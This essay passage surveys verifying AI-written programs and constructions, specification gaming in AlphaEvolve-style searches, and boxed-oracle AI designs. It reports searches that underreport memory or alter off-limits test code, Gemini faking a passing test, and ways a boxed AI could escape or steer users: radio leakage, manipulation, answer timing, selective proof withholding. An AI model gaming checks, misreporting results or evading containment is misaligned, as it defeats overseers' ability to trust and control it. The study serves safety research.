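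The language partly determines whether the program can send the list to somebody else. In Lean, a function that uses the network normally has a different type from one that only computes a result, so the client can rule out network use by requiring the second type. But Lean also lets a programmer substitute other compiled code for the function that the proof is about. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai et al., 2026) blocks this substitution in its acceptance check. Without such a check, the proof could be about a harmless function while the running program uses a different one.

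### What AI systems can now prove

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, introduced the term "vericoding" for generating verified programs from formal specifications. They collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for the Rust language), removed any existing programs and proofs, and asked nine language models to supply new ones, usually with five attempts per task. The share of tested tasks that at least one model solved was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. In a separate experiment, adding an ordinary-language description of what the program was for made no significant difference to the success rate.

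Two smaller benchmarks in Lean also require the AI system to write the specification. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has 189 tasks, and *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has 161. Both were very hard for the models of the time, but *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports much better results on CLEVER, and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) does so on VERINA. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also reports much better results on a newer benchmark in Rust.

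| Benchmark | Result at publication | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Verina, 189 tasks | o3 proved 4.9% in one attempt | Ganguly and colleagues settled all 189 |
| CLEVER, 161 tasks | 1 solved from description to proof | Sosso and colleagues report up to 59 |
| VeriContest, 1,007 tasks | GPT-5.5 proved 13.95% in one attempt | Serbanuta and colleagues report all 1,007 |

The two columns sometimes measure different things. Ganguly and colleagues count a task as settled if their system proves or disproves the statement. Serbanuta and colleagues translated the Rust programs and specifications into Lean and let Claude Opus 5.5 submit each proof up to 40 times, whereas the original test required a Verus proof at the first attempt. Still, the median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, so finding a proof for a short program is no longer a major obstacle.

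Producing both the program and the proof is harder. *VeriBase* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro did both for 66.7% of Verina's tasks, and for 80.2% with a library of ready-made theorems. Larger software is harder still. Li and colleagues built a benchmark from 108 real software libraries, and their best result in August 2026 was 22.2%. Ganguly and colleagues generated statements about translated Rust programs, including some meant to be false. Their system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 within 30 minutes each.

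On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92% of the tasks but a correct specification for only 48%. As proofs become easier to produce, it matters more that the specification is correct.

### Weak and vacuous specifications

Thakur and colleagues designed CLEVER to exclude specifications that allow vacuous solutions. Sosso and colleagues nevertheless judged 80 of its 161 reference specifications to be faulty after three AI systems had worked through the benchmark. Thakur and colleagues reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

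One common fault was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, a specification should require that "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest number". If it instead requires that "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest number", no program can meet it, because the empty list fails the condition whatever the program returns. Someone trying to prove a program correct will notice a fault like that. A fault that makes the specification too weak is easier to miss, because the proof still succeeds. The three AI systems proved programs correct against 34, 33 and 24 of the faulty specifications.

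Sosso and colleagues also found a weakness in how CLEVER compares an AI-written specification P with its reference Q. It asks for a proof that, for every program f,

(P(f,x) for all x) if and only if (Q(f,x) for all x).

If no program can meet P and none can meet Q, both sides are false for every f. The equivalence then holds even if P and Q are unrelated, as happened with two of the tasks. Comparing P and Q separately for each x would prevent this.

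Verina's creators tested their specifications on wrong answers as well as right ones. One task is to remove the item at position k from a list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, the answer is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The postcondition has three parts, and a wrong answer tests each of them:

| Requirement | Wrong answer that it excludes |
|---|---|
| The result is one item shorter | [1, 2, 4] |
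| Items before position k stay the same | [2, 2, 4, 5] |
| Items after position k move one place left | [1, 2, 4, 4] |

If the client forgot the last requirement, the specification would accept [1, 2, 4, 4], and the test would reveal the gap. But such tests find only the gaps that somebody thought to look for. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) still found 12 postconditions in Verina that were too weak and 4 that were incorrect. Bursuc and colleagues examined by hand a sample of their own successes and found about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. When a Dafny specification was weak, the models sometimes gave a trivial solution, which Bursuc and colleagues regard as a correct response.

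The problem can be much worse when the AI system also writes the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced another team's Dafny pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked little more than that they stop and don't crash. The pipeline's prompt contained test cases instead of a postcondition, and Dafny assumes such test cases hold during verification. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the way people report the results, not the pipeline.

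A simple check, like the one in Vempaty and colleagues' pipeline, can reject programs that have no postcondition or whose postcondition never refers to the agreed specification. It cannot detect a bad specification. In their example, a condition called MaxCorrect is meant to require that the result be the largest number in a list, but it only requires the result to be at least 0. A program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] therefore passes. Between 11% and 15% of the programs their pipeline accepted failed hidden tests. *Path2Spec* (2026) found a similar problem in an earlier tool for Java, many of whose verified specifications had no postcondition or only "ensures true".

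### How often unchecked properties fail without an adversary

Even a good specification leaves some of a program's properties unconstrained, and several studies have measured how often these turn out badly without anyone intending it.

Breen and colleagues compiled their verified programs to Python and ran them on the original competition tests. Of 127 programs for easy and medium problems, 38 passed, 83 ran out of time, 6 ran out of memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The translation into Python caused some of the slowness, though they did not measure how much, so the figures overstate how often the AI system chose a slow method. But Li and colleagues found that AI systems did sometimes meet Verina's specifications with programs whose running time grows exponentially, and the researchers had to add instructions about speed to every task.

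Ye, Ghai and colleagues asked an AI system to write faster versions of Verina's 189 reference programs and prove that each gives the same results as the original. It succeeded for 156. One reference program finds the longest increasing subsequence of a list by trying to include or skip each number, which can mean 2ⁿ combinations for n numbers. The new program fills in a table with one entry per number, and was over 4,000 times faster. Another reference program computes integer square roots by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on, like Kreitz's second program, and its replacement was 21 times faster. Most improvements were small, with a median of about 12% across all 189 tasks. The results show how much programs that give the same results can differ in speed, but they don't measure how AI systems choose between such programs, because people wrote the reference programs to be correct rather than fast.

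The best evidence on security comes from *BaxBench* (2025), which asks AI systems to write the server side of web applications. Its 392 tasks cover 28 scenarios in each of 14 programming frameworks. The benchmark runs functional tests on each program, then attacks it with exploits written by experts. The functional tests stand in for the specification, and security is a side property. *MACGen* (2026) reports that 45.66% of the programs by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, passed the functional tests, but only 21.17% also withstood the exploits.

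*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) repeated the 28 scenarios in three setups. Without a security reminder, 51 of the 73 working programs withstood the exploits. With a reminder written by BaxBench's creators to match the exploits, 49 of 58 did. The samples are small and the reminder is unrealistically helpful, but security improved when the client asked for it. The true share of secure programs may be lower in every setup, since a program that withstands these exploits may be vulnerable to others.

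Whether other programmers would accept the code is harder to test automatically. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of software projects to review AI-written changes from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. The AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to respond to feedback.

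| Programs that passed | Later test | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 127 verified Dafny programs | Time and memory limits | 70% |
| GPT-4o's working BaxBench programs | Exploits | 54% |
| 73 working BaxBench programs from 2026 | Exploits | 30% |
| SWE-bench Verified changes | Maintainers' review | about 50% |

The company Cognition has since built a benchmark around this kind of review. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which tests whether a maintainer would merge a change into the project. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a list of maintainers' criteria covering style and the project's conventions as well as behavior.

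Only the Dafny programs in the table came with proofs. The others had passed tests, which are weaker than proofs because they cover only some inputs. But proving the same functional requirements would not have made the BaxBench programs secure or the SWE-bench changes readable, except where the problem came from a bug the tests missed. Neutral selection offers little protection for properties like these, because bad witnesses are common. The figures are much weaker evidence about deliberately harmful properties, such as a hidden function that copies data to a stranger, because a prover is unlikely to produce them by accident.

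### Whether proofs settle trust in AI-written code

*Lies, Damned Lies and Proofs* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by people who work on verified software for AI security, argues that someone still needs to read a program even if a client can check its proof in seconds. The reasons it gives concern both the specification and the checker.

A proof may be about the wrong thing. In one example, an early version of Google's Gemini was asked to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program. The model rewrote the program correctly, ran the test on its own version and reported success. Similarly, an AI system that translates a program into a proof assistant's language may prove the translation correct even though the original is faulty. The proof may also depend on a simplified description of the hardware. The client can describe the hardware in more detail, but then has a much longer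 specification to review.

The checker may accept invalid proofs. ACL2, an older proof assistant, has a command that turns off some of its safeguards, and the post uses it to "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. Developers of the proof assistant Agda had recorded 83 issues under the label "false", for ways of proving a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Nine of these were still open. The post advises treating the prover as an AI that will exploit such flaws if it is rewarded for doing so, not as a trustworthy colleague.

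Some readers replied that these flaws are repairable. One blamed Lean's weaknesses on a lack of effort, not on any basic difficulty, and knew of no holes in its kernel, the small program that makes the final check. The same reader later pointed to Comparator, a newer tool for checking untrusted Lean proofs. Ganguly and colleagues use Comparator, which runs separately from the AI system, rejects proofs with gaps and allows only approved axioms. Their own software keeps the AI system from changing the theorem. Another reader suggested writing software in Lean from the start, so that no translation is needed and only the compiler could introduce a difference. The post's writers agreed that this would be simpler, but expected most people to keep using Python and TypeScript.

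One can at least test a translation of existing code against the original. Serbanuta and colleagues ran their translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every result matched the Rust original's, but the cases came from only 105 of the 1,007 problems.

The replies answer the objections about the checker fairly well, but a better checker does not fix a weak specification. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026), which is optimistic about formal methods, accepts this and proposes a division of labor in which "the verifier check[s] the answer" and people check the question. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a more skeptical talk, points to the gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the program and the real world. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since both leave the client to decide what to ask for.

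CLEVER's record shows that this job is hard even for specialists working on short programs, and that AI systems can help, since they found the faults that its creators had missed. But a client who lets the same system write the program and approve the specification lets it influence both W(φ) and the choice of witness. To guard against this, the reader who defended Lean writes the main theorem statements with as little help from AI as possible. The reader expects any mistakes in those statements to then be random, rather than chosen by an AI system.

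## Circuits and mathematical constructions found by automated search

Many designs have no known formal proof of correctness. An engineer who wants a new circuit, or a mathematician who wants an unusual geometric arrangement, can instead have a computer generate candidates, test each one and keep the best.

A test on samples is weaker than a proof, since a design can pass and still fail on an untested input. The central argument otherwise applies, with the test in place of the specification. Passing guarantees only the properties that all passing designs share, and the search determines the design's other properties.

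### A circuit that evolved on one chip

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a 1996 experiment in which a computer designed a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose memory determines what its cells do and how they connect. The search used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's cells, and 1,800 bits fully specified its configuration. Ideally, the output would be a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

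The task would be easy with a clock, but the circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds. Many people thought 100 cells could not do it.

The search was a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. In each generation it loaded every string into the real chip and measured the resulting circuit. It then kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones by altering strings that had scored well, usually recombining them too.

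Each measurement used ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone in random order, while an instrument added up the output voltage over each burst. If A is the total for the 1 kHz bursts and B the total for the 10 kHz bursts, the score was proportional to

|k₁A − k₂B|,

where k₁ and k₂ are two nearly equal constants. When Thompson set both to 1, the instrument's slightly different response to the two tones gave a small score to useless circuits that merely passed the input through, and the search got stuck on them. The final constants gave such circuits a score of zero.

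The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best one was mostly copying its input to its output, and by generation 3,500 it seemed to work perfectly. The last stray spikes in the output disappeared around generation 4,100. The whole search ran for 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks. The final circuit gave 0 volts for 1 kHz and 5 volts for 10 kHz. Earlier circuits had done the reverse, which could also score well because the score ignores the sign of the difference between the two outputs.

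### What the score left open

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs at constant values, keeping each change that did no harm. Only 32 of the 100 cells were needed. Some of these had no chain of connections to the circuit's output. One had an output connected to nothing, yet holding it constant severely damaged the circuit's performance. The unconnected cells probably influenced their neighbors through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

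The circuit's behavior also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly within about 5 degrees of 31.2°C, the range in which it had evolved. At 23.5°C, which Thompson reached by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone was unsteady. At 43.0°C, with a light bulb next to the chip, the output for the 10 kHz tone was unsteady. Because it had no clock, the circuit could measure time only by the electrical properties of its components, which change with temperature.

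Thompson then loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson reports no trial on a second chip, but suggests that the circuit might well fail there because every chip has slightly different delays.

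All of these were side properties, since the score depended only on the output voltage for two tones, measured in one corner of one chip in one laboratory. A circuit that used electromagnetic coupling could score as well as one that used only the proper connections. The score in one corner also did not determine the score in another, as the change of winner shows. The test conditions acted as unwritten parts of the specification, so a circuit would have lost points for failing at 28°C whenever the laboratory was that cool, but not for failing at 43°C.

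Selection neither rewarded nor penalized circuits for failing in the heat. Some properties that were not selected for turned out well. Although the circuit had evolved on only two tones, at the usual temperature it gave a steady 5 volts for every tested tone above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for every one below 1.6 kHz.

### How AlphaEvolve finds constructions

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, also keeps a population of candidates and selects the best, but its candidates are computer programs, and a language model modifies them. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results in most cases and improved on them in several.

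The user supplies an evaluator, which is code that runs each program and scores the result. The language model receives some of the better programs and writes variations on them. The evaluator scores these, and the best become the basis for the next round. Usually each program is itself a search method that gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so one slow call to the language model can lead to millions of quick trials.

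One of the problems asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 6 for circles in the plane and 12 for spheres in ordinary space. In 11 dimensions the record was 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. The evaluator placed the centers of 593 spheres of radius 1 at distance 2 from the middle and added a penalty of 2 − d for each pair of centers whose distance d was less than 2. A total of zero would mean a valid arrangement, but computers round numbers, so the search usually ends slightly above zero. If the total is below about 10⁻²⁰, a short mathematical argument shows that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

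AlphaEvolve placed 112 points on a 64 by 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. An earlier AI-assisted search had reached 110. Squared distances on a grid are whole numbers, so a computer can verify the construction by comparing all 683,760 pairs of sides that share a point, without rounding.

In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve the lower bounds for nine Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number R(r,s) is the smallest n such that any group of n people must contain either r people who all know each other or s people who are all strangers. A group of n people with neither proves that R(r,s) is at least n + 1. AlphaEvolve found such a group of 236 people for R(4,20), which raised the lower bound from 234 to 237.

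Such searches have become cheap. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports breaking ten circle-packing records at a cost of $28, using a single Python script. General-purpose models now find constructions too. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, Bischoff reported in *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude had taken days to beat a record for elliptic curves that mathematicians had worked on for years.

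When a construction has to work for infinitely many cases, testing some of them is not enough. Georgiev and colleagues looked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in three-dimensional grids of p³ points that wrap around at the edges. AlphaEvolve produced a recipe that worked for many primes p. A second AI system, Deep Think, then proved that for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, the set has at most

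p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, which is 53 out of 125 for p = 5. A third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into one that Lean could check. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, and the researchers checked it by hand.

### How searches exploit imprecise evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the setup instead of solving the problem. Most of their examples involve a mistaken checker, which gives a good score to an object that does not deserve it:

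| Task | Weak point of the evaluator | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Find a function that gives a certain integral an extreme value | Very irregular functions fooled the numerical integration and got impossibly high scores | Allow only simple step functions (proposed for a later attempt) |
| Arrange seven endless cylinders so that each touches all the others | Rounding errors could make nearly parallel cylinders seem to touch | Require all contacts to lie within a cube of side 100 |
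| Guess a hidden function by asking questions about it | The language model that answered the questions sometimes gave the formula away | Restrict it to "yes" and "no" |

Searches for better software have run into the same problem. In *Vulcan* (2025), a language model wrote programs that decide which data a computer should keep in its cache, a small fast memory. The evaluator scored the best programs 3% to 5.1% better than a standard method. But the programs had to report how much extra memory they used, and they consistently underreported it, so they exceeded the memory budget.

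*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a similar search for rules about what a language model should keep in its working memory. The evaluator did not check basic features of the output, such as its size, and the search exploited this gap in two quite different ways. At iteration 1,264 of one run, it also altered testing code that was supposed to be off limits. The paper recommends enforcing such limits in the software that applies the changes, as well as in the prompt.

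In one case Georgiev and colleagues specified the wrong quantity to minimize. They wanted to know how few triangles a network can contain, given its share of possible links. Each network gives a point on a chart, with links along the bottom and triangles up the side, and the true minimum is a known curve. They asked for 100 networks, joined the points with straight lines, and scored the area underneath, with a smaller area counting as better. But parts of the true curve bulge upward, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. The search chose points that cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and the resulting area was smaller than the area under the true curve, even though every network was genuine and the evaluator computed the area correctly.

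The researchers repaired the score using the fact that the minimum never falls as links are added and never rises with a slope above 3. From each point they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right. The region below all these lines contains the region below the true curve, so no choice of points can beat the optimum. With this score, the search converged to the right answer.

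For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, researchers prompted AlphaEvolve to find a program that works for a grid of any size n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares, but the one the researchers plotted for other sizes gave inconsistent results there. The loose specification was to blame, and the obvious fix would be to test other sizes too.

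When the requirements are written only in the evaluator's code, it can be hard to tell a loose specification from a mistaken checker. For example, a missing size check is a mistake in the checker if the rules limit the size; otherwise, the rules are too loose.

A strict checker from the start would prevent many of these exploits, but a search also needs guidance. Thompson's early attempts, which recorded only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, failed. Georgiev and colleagues likewise found that gradually changing scores sometimes guide the search better. In *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026), the evaluator accepted a better value for a mathematical constant only with a proof in Lean. An evolutionary search used for comparison tried 103 programs, of which 88 passed without improving on the starting value and 15 failed.

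A common compromise is to search with a fast, approximate score and then check the result exactly. Georgiev and colleagues used both fast rounded arithmetic and slower exact fractions for one of their problems. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) takes a similar approach to formulas for simulating physical systems. A language model proposes the structure of a formula, ordinary software calculates and tests the numbers, and selected results are then confirmed with exact fractions.

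### One stated property, or years of use

A mathematician often wants a construction only for its stated property. The 236-person Ramsey example proves the new bound no matter how the search found it. Nagda and colleagues report that the search programs for one Ramsey number did not seem to work for others, and that for two of the smallest numbers the language model reproduced known solutions from memory. Neither fact weakens the bounds. Once an exact check has confirmed the stated property, the side properties may not matter.

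Unverified properties matter more when mathematicians hope to learn something from a construction found by search. AlphaEvolve improved the records for packing 11 and 12 hexagons into a larger hexagon, but the final arrangement was not completely symmetric, and a human mathematician later refined it. Georgiev and colleagues also note that the programs from their usual setup can be hard to interpret. To get an understandable pattern, they had to ask for short, readable programs and test them on many problem sizes.

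A physical device has to keep working in conditions nobody listed. A tone detector may end up in a hot car, with an aging power supply, on a chip from another factory. Thompson planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This would exclude many fragile circuits, but, as the paper acknowledges, no test can cover every combination of conditions.

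Engineers usually avoid the problem by dividing a circuit into separate parts, limiting how these interact, and often using a clock to keep them in step. The circuit then behaves much like its simple digital description on any chip of the same type. Thompson dropped these restrictions to let the search use every physical effect available, and argues that the resulting circuit probably takes up much less silicon than a conventional one. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* reports that evolved hardware has nevertheless not reached mainstream use. Manufacturers do, however, use the small differences between chips to give each chip its own identity.

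## The imagined AI that may only prove theorems

Thompson opened the laboratory windows and found that the tone detector depended on temperature. Some AI safety researchers worry that an AI far more capable than its users could produce designs with flaws that none of the users' tests would expose, especially if the AI put the flaws there on purpose. One response is to restrict what the AI may hand over. In the most extreme version, it hands over no object, and its users learn only whether a certain theorem now has a proof.

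### An AI that only answers questions

An oracle AI acts on the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examine ways of controlling one and find considerable difficulties even with this narrow role. For example, the AI could talk its user into giving it more power. It might promise an end to poverty and disease, or guess each person's weaknesses and play rivals off against each other.

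Bostrom returned to oracles in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, Bostrom counts calculators as superintelligent oracles for a narrow subject. A calculator is harmless partly because a sum has only one right answer, whereas a request for a plan may have many good answers. Bostrom argues that even an AI built as a tool, with no goals of its own, would need a powerful search process, which can return a solution with unforeseen effects.

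The next set of notes, *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, considers a tool that searches for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible. The tool scores each plan by the number of paperclips, so how appealing a plan sounds doesn't affect its score. But the user may still not notice the perverse way the plan would work. A reader of the notes gives a more everyday example, a route-planning service that learns from feedback about past trips. If a trip that never reaches its destination doesn't count against the route, the service may start recommending roads with more accidents.

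### From a sealed chamber to one bit

In a short dialogue, Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, follows the idea of restricting the answers as far as it will go. Alice thinks that an AI that only answers questions sounds pretty safe. Bob asks what happens if its designers get its goals wrong and it wants to do something else. Alice keeps adding restrictions, and Bob keeps finding ways around them:

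| Alice's restriction | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| Seal the computer in a chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for its answers | Currents in its transistors affect the radio waves that leave the chamber |
| Run it inside three layers of simulation and tell it nothing about the hardware | It can manipulate the person who reads the answers |
| Don't tell it about humans | It may deduce a great deal from its own code |
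| Allow answers of only a few bits | It can send information through the timing of its answers |
| Control the timing, and ask only which of two policies is better | Its answer could steer the future toward a hostile AI |
| Let it prove only theorems fixed in advance, and send each proof to a verifier that outputs 0 or 1 and that thermite then destroys | This might work, but it is useless |

The theorems in the last row are statements in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive almost all of ordinary mathematics.

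The last two restrictions both leave the AI a single bit of output, but Bob accepts only one of them. If Alice asks which policy is better, the AI can give either answer regardless of the truth, and she can't check it. If she asks for a proof, a sound verifier outputs 1 only when the AI has supplied a correct proof. Even an AI with terrible goals can't get a 1 for a statement that has no proof. It can only change the output by withholding a proof it could have given, which produces a 0.

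A 0 therefore means only that no valid proof arrived. Even an honest AI could not always determine whether a proof exists, as an argument in *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* shows. Suppose a machine could determine, for every statement, whether Peano arithmetic proves it. We could then take any program T and ask the machine about the statement "there is a number N such that T halts after N steps". If the statement has a proof, T halts. If T halts, the statement has a proof, because we can write out all N steps. We could therefore use the machine to determine which programs halt, and no program can do that. The same argument works for ZF, provided that ZF proves no false statement of this kind.

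The verifier must also be sound, and it is the only part of Alice's system that has to process whatever the AI writes. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026, and that Lean's kernel and several other checkers had some. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being told to. People responded by using many independent checkers, 36 of them in one public collection, and by building checkers that come with a proof of their own correctness.

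### One true answer, or a choice of designs

The safety of Alice's last system does not extend to constructive proofs that the client gets to use. "Is there a design that meets φ?" has one true answer, whoever looks for it, but "Give me a design that meets φ" may have a great many correct answers, and the prover picks one of them from W(φ). If Alice removed the thermite and extracted the witness from the proof, her verifier would work as before, but the AI would be choosing a design for her.

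The number of bits in that choice is log₂|W(φ)|. Thompson's search, for instance, had to set 1,800 bits to configure part of a chip. If only one configuration in a million met some specification, the specification would account for about 20 bits, and the prover would choose the other 1,780. With the thermite in place, the prover controls at most one bit, and only if a proof exists.

However, several one-bit answers can add up to a design. In the toy case, a client who wants a multiple of 5 below 256 could build one in binary, digit by digit from the left. At each step the client asks for a proof that some multiple of 5 begins with the digits so far followed by a 0. If the verifier outputs 1, the client writes 0; otherwise the client writes 1. An AI that supplies every proof it can will lead the client to 00000000, which is 0. An AI can lead the client to 11111111, which is 255, by never supplying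 a proof. It has to withhold the first six, but the last two don't exist, because none of 252, 253 and 254 is divisible by 5. By choosing which proofs to withhold, the AI can steer the client to any of the 52 witnesses, which gives it back all 5.7 bits of choice. One way for the client to prevent this is to write a 1 only after receiving a proof that no witness continues with a 0.

These bit counts measure how many objects the prover can choose among, not how dangerous those objects are. If exactly two bridge designs meet a specification and one of them collapses after ten years, the prover controls only one bit but can kill everyone on the bridge by choosing that design. An AI writing a long proof may have millions of bits of choice about how to write it, but those choices can do little harm if only a sound verifier ever reads the proof.

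Harm depends on whether any of the AI's options leads to a disaster and whether the AI can find that option. One bit from Alice's verifier is fairly safe because she can think through both outcomes before she turns the machine on, which nobody could do for 2¹⁷⁸⁰ chip designs. Even one bit is dangerous if she plans badly for one of the outcomes. For example, if she decides to switch off a safety system unless the AI proves that the system is needed, the AI can get it switched off by giving no proof.

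### When the AI suggests what to prove

Bob calls the final system useless because most of the mathematical work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organization in the dialogue, is thinking up theorems. He can recall almost no time when the researchers knew exactly which statement they wanted to prove and could not settle it, "except for maybe 7 days at a time".

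Alice then asks whether the AI could suggest theorems too, and perhaps show the researchers the form of a "tiling agent", MIRI's term for an AI that can build successors with the same basic design and goals. Bob becomes very worried again, because an AI that outlines a framework for building AI and proves something about it could "smuggle in some deadly trick of decision theory". One such trick is Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff determines an agent's decisions. Someone who knew that a finished AI had this weakness could control it with an absurd promise.

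In this case the AI may choose φ as well as the witness. Even if the theorem is true and its proof is flawless, the AI has decided which properties the theorem covers. If it knows 1,024 true and interesting theorems and may present only one, it makes a 10-bit choice before anyone checks a proof. The researchers would also be inclined to build on whatever it gave them, since that was why they asked.

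Bob's objection is stronger for some suggestions than for others. People can read a suggested theorem, reject it, or restate it in their own terms, and they need not build anything from it for years. An unhelpful theorem about prime numbers is much less dangerous than a subtly flawed AI design. But the suggestions that could help MIRI most are the ones Bob fears, because they are about AI design.

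### Testing the charge of uselessness on the Riemann hypothesis

As an example, Alice would ask her system whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable in ZF. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it sharply limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's AI model Claude.

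A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had the same statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of them have been proved, assuming set theory, never to accept an invalid proof. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected them.

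This is close to Alice's verifier, because the theorem was fixed in advance and the final output was a yes, but the search was much less restricted than hers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, collects reports from the first days, including one by Quanta Magazine that contrasts these months of guided work with hundreds of OpenAI results from October, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge's proof doesn't show that an AI could have proved the Riemann hypothesis from inside Alice's box, though perhaps a stronger one could have.

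The answer "yes" was useful by itself. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if the hypothesis is true. Results that had depended on it became theorems, and would have even if thermite had destroyed the proof.

But mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. Someone who was already 95% sure gains only about 0.07 bits from learning that it is. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as explaining that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Any such advance would be in the proof, which Alice's system destroys.

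So far this proof has been hard to learn from. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes Alpöge calling the attempt an "unreadable travesty of slop". Readability was a side property that the Lean checkers did not test. Mathematicians now hope to extract the proof's ideas, for which they need the whole proof, including all the choices Claude and Alpöge made in it.

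None of this refutes Bob, who had already conceded that Alice's machine would put certain fields of mathematics decades ahead but thought it would put MIRI's field ahead by "maybe a week or a month". The Riemann hypothesis had been stated in 1859 and still needed a proof, but MIRI lacked the right questions, which an AI that proves any provable statement doesn't supply.

People disagree about whether AI can supply the theorems. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) recalls a colleague who said, less than a week after the news, that AI lacks genuine creativity because it has never come up with a question on a par with Riemann's. Häggström regards this as moving the goalposts. If the colleague is right, Alice's system still depends on people to think up the theorems. If Häggström's confidence in AI is justified, an AI could think them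 up too, but it couldn't tell anyone about them without leaving the box.

Bob also sets a very high standard for usefulness in the dialogue. He counts an AI as useful only if it could protect the world from other, more dangerous AIs, and anything less is "one more thingy" in a big pool. By ordinary standards, some predetermined theorems are useful, because a client can design something first and ask only for a proof about it. Conoly and colleagues, for instance, spent months extending a compiler's proof to cover secrecy. A machine that confirmed that the compiler keeps its guarantee would have been valuable without influencing how the compiler works.

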